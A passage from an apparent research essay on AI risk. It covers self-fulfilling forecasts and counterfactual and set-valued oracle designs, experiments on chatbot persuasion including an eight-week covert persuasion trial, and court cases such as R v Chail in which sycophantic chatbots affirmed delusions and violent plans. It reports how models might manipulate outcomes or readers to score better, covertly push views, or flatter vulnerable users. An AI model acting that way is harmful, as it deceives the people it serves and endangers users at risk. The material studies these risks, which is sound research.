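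In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that selection among whole models can have the same effect. In a deliberately simple test, a program had to predict two random numbers whose average was zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Programs trained with ordinary gradient training did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the measure of success was unchanged, the programs now often learned to give a bad forecast at one step to make the next step easier. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

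Language models first learn from text that already exists, which is neither of these situations. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model's forecasts never influenced its training data, so training does not reward it for taking its influence into account. But the data also contain no case in which its forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't, so training does not penalise it for doing so either. What the model does once people start reading its forecasts then depends on how it generalises. It may well have learned the relevant reasoning, because people often write about the effects of predictions.

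Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model that did seek good scores would push the world towards predictability, and predictable worlds are not generally pleasant. They note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They describe what could happen if a model acquired such an aim, and do not claim that models generally acquire it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways this aim might arise, including a model that learns to search over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, and commercial competition that keeps whichever forecasters do well.

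One response is to change the training so that the consequences of a published answer can never affect it. The Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to do this. An older response keeps the rewards but gives them only when the answer could have had no influence.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their version of this idea the counterfactual oracle. (Their paper also proposes an oracle limited to a short list of safe answers.) It works as follows:

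1. The operators ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as whether the bank will fail this month.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody may read yet.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability such as 1 in 100, to erase the answer.
4. If the draw erases it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic checker waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. Otherwise the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down and only then read the answer.

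Write E for the event that the draw erases the answer, F for the quantity in question and o for the oracle's answer. With a strictly proper score, the oracle earns the highest expected reward with

o = the expected value of F, given E.

The oracle's answer is its best estimate of what will happen if nobody reads that answer. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the design, no arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when the oracle can earn a reward. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world through its answer and the means to do so.

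In the bank example, suppose the risk of failure is 5% if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle's best answer is then 5%. A forecast of 97% would now score worse instead of tying, because the oracle is scored only when no depositor sees the forecast and no panic follows. When the newspaper does print the 5%, the true risk rises to about 5.7%, so the forecast is slightly wrong but does little harm.

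But if rumours have already raised the risk of a run to 60%, the oracle reports 60%, and publishing that forecast raises the risk to 63%. The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run, but its forecast can still contribute to one.

In a small experiment on the gap between a forecast and what happens after people read it, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the companies earned fixed amounts from 25 down to 0. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network correctly predicted 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people read that prediction. The network's error fell to zero on the unread predictions but not on the ones people read. The self-consistent prediction for that company,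 which would have come true after people read it, was 10.5, but the design did not train the network to find it.

A counterfactual oracle is therefore most useful when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. A driver, for example, wants to know that a crash is coming so that they can avoid it. The oracle is much less useful to a bank regulator who has to plan for the week after the forecast is published. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle's answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads it knows that the condition "nobody reads this" is false.

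The need for an automatic check also rules out many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure and records the result. The operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then be a forecast of the world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Hubinger and colleagues describe a wider form of this problem, in which other AI systems predict the hidden forecast and people act on those predictions instead. They are generally pessimistic about telling a language model to assume that people will ignore its output.

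Forecasters can also give a separate probability for each action the reader might take. In the simplified Covid-19 example, an outbreak is certain if people do nothing and impossible if they take precautions, and both statements stay true after publication. The difficulty returns when people use these forecasts to choose between actions. Hudson retells an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster falsely gives the better action a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes the worse one, whose results are easier to predict, and the loss falls to 0.562. The false forecast is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the action it describes. Hudson proved that the incentive to steer the choice disappears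 if two or more forecasters compete and each gains only what the others lose. In toy experiments, this kind of training could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

### Answering with a set

People consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so Heitzig does not treat influence itself as the problem. He sees the danger in the oracle's freedom to choose when several answers are self-consistent. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single probability, with the set fixed by a mathematical rule that leaves the oracle nothing to choose.

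Let C be the reported set, and let f(C) now stand for the true probability after the oracle has reported C. A reader may narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so Heitzig requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

The set contains every probability that could result from some reading of it, and no others. The empty subset counts as a reading and stands for giving no answer, so the set always includes the probability without a forecast. Many sets may meet this condition, and the oracle has to report the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem, a standard result in order theory, guarantees that a smallest one exists. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains only the usual single number.

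The rule can be simple for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the oracle may report only intervals, a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, and the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to the numbers in it. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent answer the oracle would reach if asked repeatedly from that starting point. For the bank whose risk is 5% without a forecast, the oracle reports 5% to 5.9%. If rumours have already raised the risk to 60%, it reports 60% to 94.1%.

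The rule takes away the oracle's choice but makes its report depend heavily on the estimated starting point. At 49% the oracle reports roughly 6% to 49%, and at 51% it reports 51% to 94%. A small error near the threshold would therefore change how depositors respond to the newspaper. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent answer, which for the original bank gives a range of 5% to 94.1%. A depositor can do very little with that range, but a regulator might value learning that the bank's survival depends almost entirely on what people believe.

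So far the proposal consists of theorems and a worked example about a startup. Heitzig leaves open how an oracle should estimate people's reactions to answers it never gives, when only the published answer can be compared with what actually happens. If training could bias those estimates, the bias would reintroduce the discretion that the rule removes.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have trained language models that forecast real events well, but they do not appear to have tested whether a deployed model chooses its forecasts for their effects.

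Most training of forecasting models so far could not have rewarded them for choosing predictions that make themselves true. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on about 100,000 historical questions, some 90,000 of them synthetic. The forecasts were accurate enough to make a profit in simulated betting, but the events were already over, so no forecast could have influenced them. Hubinger and colleagues describe this situation, in which training neither rewards nor penalises a model for considering its own influence.

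*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the risky arrangement. Every evening the system gave new questions to language-model agents, which searched the web and produced probabilities. The next evening it looked up what had happened and used the results as rewards to update the models. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. One sample question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F, which no forecast can change. Han and colleagues were not testing whether forecasts could affect outcomes, but if the questions were about banks or share prices, and traders read the answers overnight, the same loop could reward a model for moving the market.

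Suspicious forecasts from such a system would also be hard to interpret. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%. This may only mean that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly, so extreme forecasts are weak evidence that a model is trying to influence events. A better test would randomly choose which forecasts people will read and truthfully tell the model before it makes each one. Ordinary overconfidence should appear whether or not the model expects readers, but a model that seeks self-fulfilling answers should shift its forecasts only when it expects them, and in the direction that makes the outcome easier to predict.

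## How much conversation with AI changes beliefs and actions

Noah Smith granted that a chatbot might talk people into something terrible, but doubted that it would add much to the influence of the cults, trolls and despots they already listen to. Researchers have since run large randomised experiments to test whether a model can change people's minds, and the results seem at first to conflict. In paid surveys, a chatbot shifts opinions more in 15 minutes than champion debaters do. But a chatbot that secretly argued against its users' views during eight weeks of everyday use barely changed those views.

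### What one conversation does

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The positions covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

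The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points towards the model's side. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 15.2 points. Much of this effect occurs without a conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted their opinions by about 7 points, and talking with the same model added about 3 more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

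Persuasive power grew only modestly with a model's size. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the training that follows text prediction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

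Choosing among several drafts of each reply was inexpensive and had a larger effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a small open model and modify it, so safeguards on the largest companies' products cover only some of the persuasive models available.

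### Many claims, some of them false

The researchers also gave the models different instructions on how to argue, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or asking for the listener's views first. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and asking for the listener's views first both did worse than the plain request.

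Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues explain this by claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. They counted 466,769 claims. Across the instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but they compared only eight instructions, and the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. A later experiment that limited how much a model could write provided better evidence.

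Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. Another model checked the claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% when they told it to argue in some other way. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points. They made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average was under 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

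To test whether false claims make AI more persuasive, the researchers instructed a large Llama model to make up information. It made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of true ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

These numbers do not show whether a person could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with human persuaders of increasing skill and preparation. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade were not told whether their partner was human. In most groups, the best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues that everyone argued.

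| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance, and a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
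| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI held to human length and speed | The same | 0.0 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each crowd worker and debater, and no individual's effect exceeded the AI's average. Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They could chat with the AI, reread their own conversations with notes on how far each had shifted the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which may have been chance.

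The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the amount it could write, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow version. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is what matters, since a short message that arrives after 92 seconds differs from a long, instant one in other ways too. Three other results support the explanation based on claims. People who talked with the slow version rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, while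 ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as far. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers considered both. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. A cleaner test would keep the length and timing fixed and vary only the number of claims.

If AI persuades through claim density, the effect probably has a ceiling. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If the same curve continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in a single conversation, and few people would read them all.

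The accuracy results are stronger evidence against the reader premise, which relies on people noticing what is wrong with a text. Whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). This was also true of human persuaders, and some models were more accurate than the humans.

### Signatures and donations

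Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, and persuading someone to act may be quite different from changing their opinion. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked people to sign real petitions. Each of the two experiments used petitions from eight British campaigns, on issues such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. After about seven minutes of conversation, participants could open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

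In the September 2025 experiment, which had 8,000 participants, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In March 2026, with newer models, partly different petitions and instructions written to prompt action, the increase was 19.7 points. This means that about 20 of every 100 people who talked with the persuasive model signed but would not have done so after a chat about a neutral topic such as recycling.

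Success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. Across combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the earlier experiment and 0.18 in the later one, neither distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence on its own, because the later experiment compared only eight strategies and their effects on signing varied little, from 16 to 24 points, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

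Other results support the separation between changing opinions and getting signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions, but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. Helping people make a concrete plan to sign worked better, and letting the model combine all the strategies worked best. Opinions also shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already dislikes factory farming may need to be asked to sign right away, rather than told more about pigs.

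Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a similar effect on donations. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over a neutral chat, and Claude raised it by about 21 pence. The conversations were in writing, which suits a language model but may not suit canvassers, who work by talking. Participants were also giving away a small bonus they had only just received.

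The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

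### Eight weeks in everyday use

All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation, so they measured its effects once it took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied whether people would have the conversation at all. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, once people had got used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

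For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a confidential instruction about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every adult. Whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two against the user's existing opinion, at most once per conversation. The remaining participants used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

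Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1, which could be due to chance.

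Velez and colleagues had picked a topic that comes up easily and expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic questions on the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. A more contentious topic would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, since questions about immigration made up about 0.3% of conversations on the platform and questions about abortion 0.04%.

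### The effect of a conversation and the chance of having one

The laboratory and everyday results are compatible once we separate two quantities:

average effect on everyone = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

In the covert campaign, about 51% of the people who completed the final survey received at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side because of the instruction. Velez and colleagues put the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations, which gives

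0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035.

If the same people had instead had the open conversation, with its effect of 0.36, the average effect would have been about 0.18. Failing to reach people therefore roughly halves the effect. The remaining reduction, by a factor of about five, comes from the weakness of what people received. The chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Forgetting probably contributed too, because the effect was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey. These people were not randomly chosen, so that comparison is only suggestive.

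An earlier trial on the same platform fits this explanation. For one week of tasks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to stress social media's benefits for mental health when talking to half of the participants. The attitudes of that half moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people who got a balanced account. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks the researchers could no longer detect it. So a chatbot can covertly persuade people when somebody else makes sure that the topic comes up.

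A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made participants rate the chatbot as more biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Chatbots may also have few natural opportunities to bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, during the US midterm campaign, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

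AI's effect on public opinion is limited mainly by how many people talk with it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes this argument about online content generally. A widely seen message may reach hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, while differences in persuasiveness are rarely that large. If a conversation raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among the people who have one, and 1% of voters do, overall support rises by 0.1 points. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would increase that rise to 0.2 points, whereas getting 20% of voters to talk with the original model would increase it to 2 points.

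This protection does not extend to everyone. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's role-play had agreed to keep reading for two hours, and an engineer who checks an AI's answers for a living has to read them too. The share reached is 100% for such people, and a paid survey is a fairly good model of their position. Unlike the survey participants, they can know in advance that the system may be trying to influence them, and a warning seems to help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief that they held. ChatGPT persuaded them less well if they had been led to see it as politically biased. But it was correcting mistakes in that experiment, so suspicion can also make readers resist good advice.

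### People already persuade each other

A defender of the marginal version can accept all these measurements and still question whether AI persuasion is a new problem, since advertisers, preachers and friends change people's minds every day and society copes.

The evidence supports part of this reply. When held to human length and speed, the best models did no better than well-prepared debaters, so nothing in the experiments suggests that they have found a kind of argument nobody can resist. A short written message had most of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o. In everyday use, the covert chatbot's effect was about as large as a campaign advertisement's effect on how voters feel about a candidate, which Velez and colleagues describe as small.

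The comparison with advertising also depends heavily on the format. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots moved attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements. In its immigration test, however, the human advocate appeared in a 30-to-60-second video, while people could talk with the chatbot for more than eight minutes. Some of the difference must come from the extra time.

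The reply's main weakness is that skilled human persuaders are slow and scarce. A debater who needs a minute and a half to write 54 words can't write 294 in a second, and few world champions are available to hire. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, and 19 of them held a total of 975 conversations on political issues. Operators can run a model at the full speed that gave it its advantage, in as many conversations as they can pay for and find people to join. Fraudsters and propagandists, who used to need staff for this work, gain the most.

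Persuasive AI may not increase the total amount of persuasion. If a campaign replaces its canvassers with a model, the model's net effect is only the difference between its effect and theirs. If the model talks with people whom nobody would otherwise have contacted, its whole effect is new. Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list what AI persuasion displaces among the things future research needs to measure.

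They also had strangers persuade strangers. A message from a friend or a doctor may be much more persuasive than one from a debater, and possibly more persuasive than one from an AI. It is equally possible that some users will come to trust a chatbot the way they trust a friend.

### What this means for catastrophes

Smith's essay was about extinction, and nothing in these experiments is close to that in scale. Their relevance to a catastrophe depends on what the AI would need people to do.

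A plan that required millions of people to hold a harmful belief for years looks difficult on this evidence. Most people would never enter the necessary conversation, and those who did would lose most of the effect within months unless something renewed it. This fading matters less if the plan requires only one person to do one thing. An operator needs to be convinced only long enough to connect a system to the internet, even if they would change their mind months later. Similarly, the effect that led people to donate to Save the Children was gone four and a half months later, after the charity had received the money.

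The actions in the experiments, such as helping a charity or signing a petition against child poverty, were easy, legal and kind. Participants had little reason to resist, and many may have been glad to do these things. We therefore can't assume that the 19.7-point effect on petition signing would hold for theft, sabotage or violence. But small effects on opinions don't show that AI couldn't persuade people to commit such acts, since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that effects on opinions are a poor guide to effects on actions.

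Averages are also the wrong measure for very rare acts. Suppose a certain conversation made one person in 50,000 willing to do something monstrous. An experiment with 7,000 participants would probably include no such person, and its average would not change. The same conversation with a hundred million people would produce 2,000 of them. No experiment has found such an effect, but none of those described here was large enough to rule it out. The petition results give a reason to take the possibility seriously, because the model was best at getting people to act on views they already held. Nobody knows whether this carries over to violence, but if it does, the people at risk would be the few who were already close to it. Smith thought a human zealot would find such people even without AI.

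Ethics committees would not approve an experiment that tried to talk people into crimes. Evidence on acts that are illegal or require sacrifice will therefore have to come from staged tasks or real cases, including those of users who came to harm after long conversations with chatbots.

Long relationships are easier to study, but researchers have barely begun. Velez and colleagues followed people for twelve weeks, but most of the persuasion consisted of a few scattered sentences. Participants who had trusted the chatbot before the campaign moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who had not moved by 0.021, but the difference may be due to chance. None of the four teams gave people a long, persuasive conversation every day for months with a chatbot they had come to rely on. Such repetition might renew an effect that otherwise fades, or people might tire of the arguments and stop listening.

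## Conversations that end in self-harm, delusion or violence

Real cases provide some evidence that experiments cannot. Since 2021, several chatbot users have died by suicide, killed someone or set out to kill someone after weeks or months of conversation that relatives or psychiatrists regard as part of the cause. In the cases below, the chatbot only sent words to one person, so the channel premise held. If such a conversation helped cause a death, the strong version of the argument fails for anyone who counts a single death as serious harm. But causation is hard to establish because many of these people were already ill or unhappy.

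### R v Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, and the judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out a chatbot's replies to Chail and the opinions of three psychiatrists.

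Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages (RNZ, 2023). On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin. "I'm impressed," it replied, according to Krook (2026) in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it replied that it did not think so. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise" (Krook, 2026). On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

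The chatbot had reassured Chail about the timing of an assassination, but some of its other replies encouraged him to live. When he wrote that he would probably die, it answered that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told the police that he had remembered the words about living while he hid in the castle grounds, and had come out because of them. The judge accepted that this was why he gave up.

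The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic or autistic, but two on opposite sides of that dispute had similar views of the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, who was instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

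The judge instead gave weight to Chail's delusion that the chatbot put him in touch with a being he would rejoin after death. The judge also took into account two other aspects of his mental state, his belief about his purpose in life and his identification with a *Star Wars*-style villain. For the main offence, mental disorder as a whole reduced the sentence from 80 months to 66, before the discount for pleading guilty. Krook writes that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime, but the sentencing remarks contain no such finding. They suggest that the crime had an earlier origin, since Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, before he became psychotic, and bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

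The chatbot therefore at most reinforced an intention Chail already had, much as the models in the petition experiments mainly got signatures from people who already supported the cause.

### The later deaths

Most of what the public knows about later cases comes from lawsuits, and a complaint is one side's account, written to win the case. According to a conversation between the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026), by the end of 2025 there were at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI. The suits concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide.

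Megan Garcia brought the best-known suit against Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to the complaint, he told a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now" and died moments later (Brittain, 2025). Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that such products have a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what the chatbot contributed to his death.

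The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16, sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. OpenAI responded, in a passage quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, that ChatGPT had repeatedly refused his queries about self-harm and had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times.

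Both accounts could be true. Suppose 300 of a chatbot's replies to one person touch on suicide, and each has a 99% chance of being good. The chance that all 300 are good is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This treats the replies as independent, although a conversation that has gone wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. Many good replies are evidence that safeguards existed, but the harm may depend on a few bad ones.

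Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The lawsuits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, including a belief that she was part of a plot against him. Her killing is a harder case for the reader premise than a suicide, because she was not the reader and had no chance to refuse the text, even if every reader does.

A March 2026 lawsuit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini sent Jonathan Gavalas, 36, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026), and that his delusions ended in his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

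The number of cases against OpenAI is still growing. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them, including the Raine and Soelberg suits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). A separate federal suit for Soelberg's estate survived a motion to dismiss in April, but the judge rejected an argument about the parallel state case, not one about what ChatGPT had done, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the new complaints that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed over two days in October. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

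### How agreement could do harm

Psychiatrists, plaintiffs and the attorneys general point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OpenAI designed its model GPT-4o "to never say no". Ordinary training can produce sycophancy even if nobody intends it.

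Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Suppose people choose the more agreeable reply 60% of the time. In a standard form of this training, the effect on the model is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(r/β),

where r is the extra reward for agreeing and β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. A 60% preference corresponds to r = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.2, a model that used to agree half the time will now agree 88% of the time. The value of β is only illustrative, but the calculation shows how a mild taste among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

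OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after about a week because, it said, the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training that limited flattery. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update was released, so it can't explain his death. Lawyers for the families argue that earlier versions were already too agreeable.

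Long conversations increase the risk. The model predicts each reply from everything earlier in the conversation, so after 200 messages in which it has played a loving companion to a secret assassin, the most likely next message is another in that role. Safety training has to overcome the influence of all that text. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

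The next condition is that the user tells nobody else about the belief. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. A friend who heard about the plan might have been horrified, or called the police. If the user tells only the chatbot, its replies are the only outside check, and each time it agrees, the user has a little more reason to return to it and to state the belief more strongly.

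Telling users that their companion is a machine may not break this cycle. On 18 December Chail suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming. "I'm a robot through and through," it answered, and he asked whether its love had ever been real. The next day it told him that it was. The judge saw merit in the view that Chail tested reality on such occasions and then did not accept the results. This weakens Google's defence in the Gavalas case, although such reminders may still work for many other users.

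Experiments support parts of this account. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This last result matters most because it suggests that users will reward companies for making models that flatter them. However, greater certainty about a quarrel is very different from psychosis, so these results don't show that flattery can cause it.

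Chat transcripts from people who report harm resemble the court cases more closely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About a fifth of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. This could be because safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, or because people talk for longer once it turns romantic. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can describe delusional spirals but cannot show how often a chatbot's agreement leads to one.

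### What the published rates measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimates amount to

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people, and
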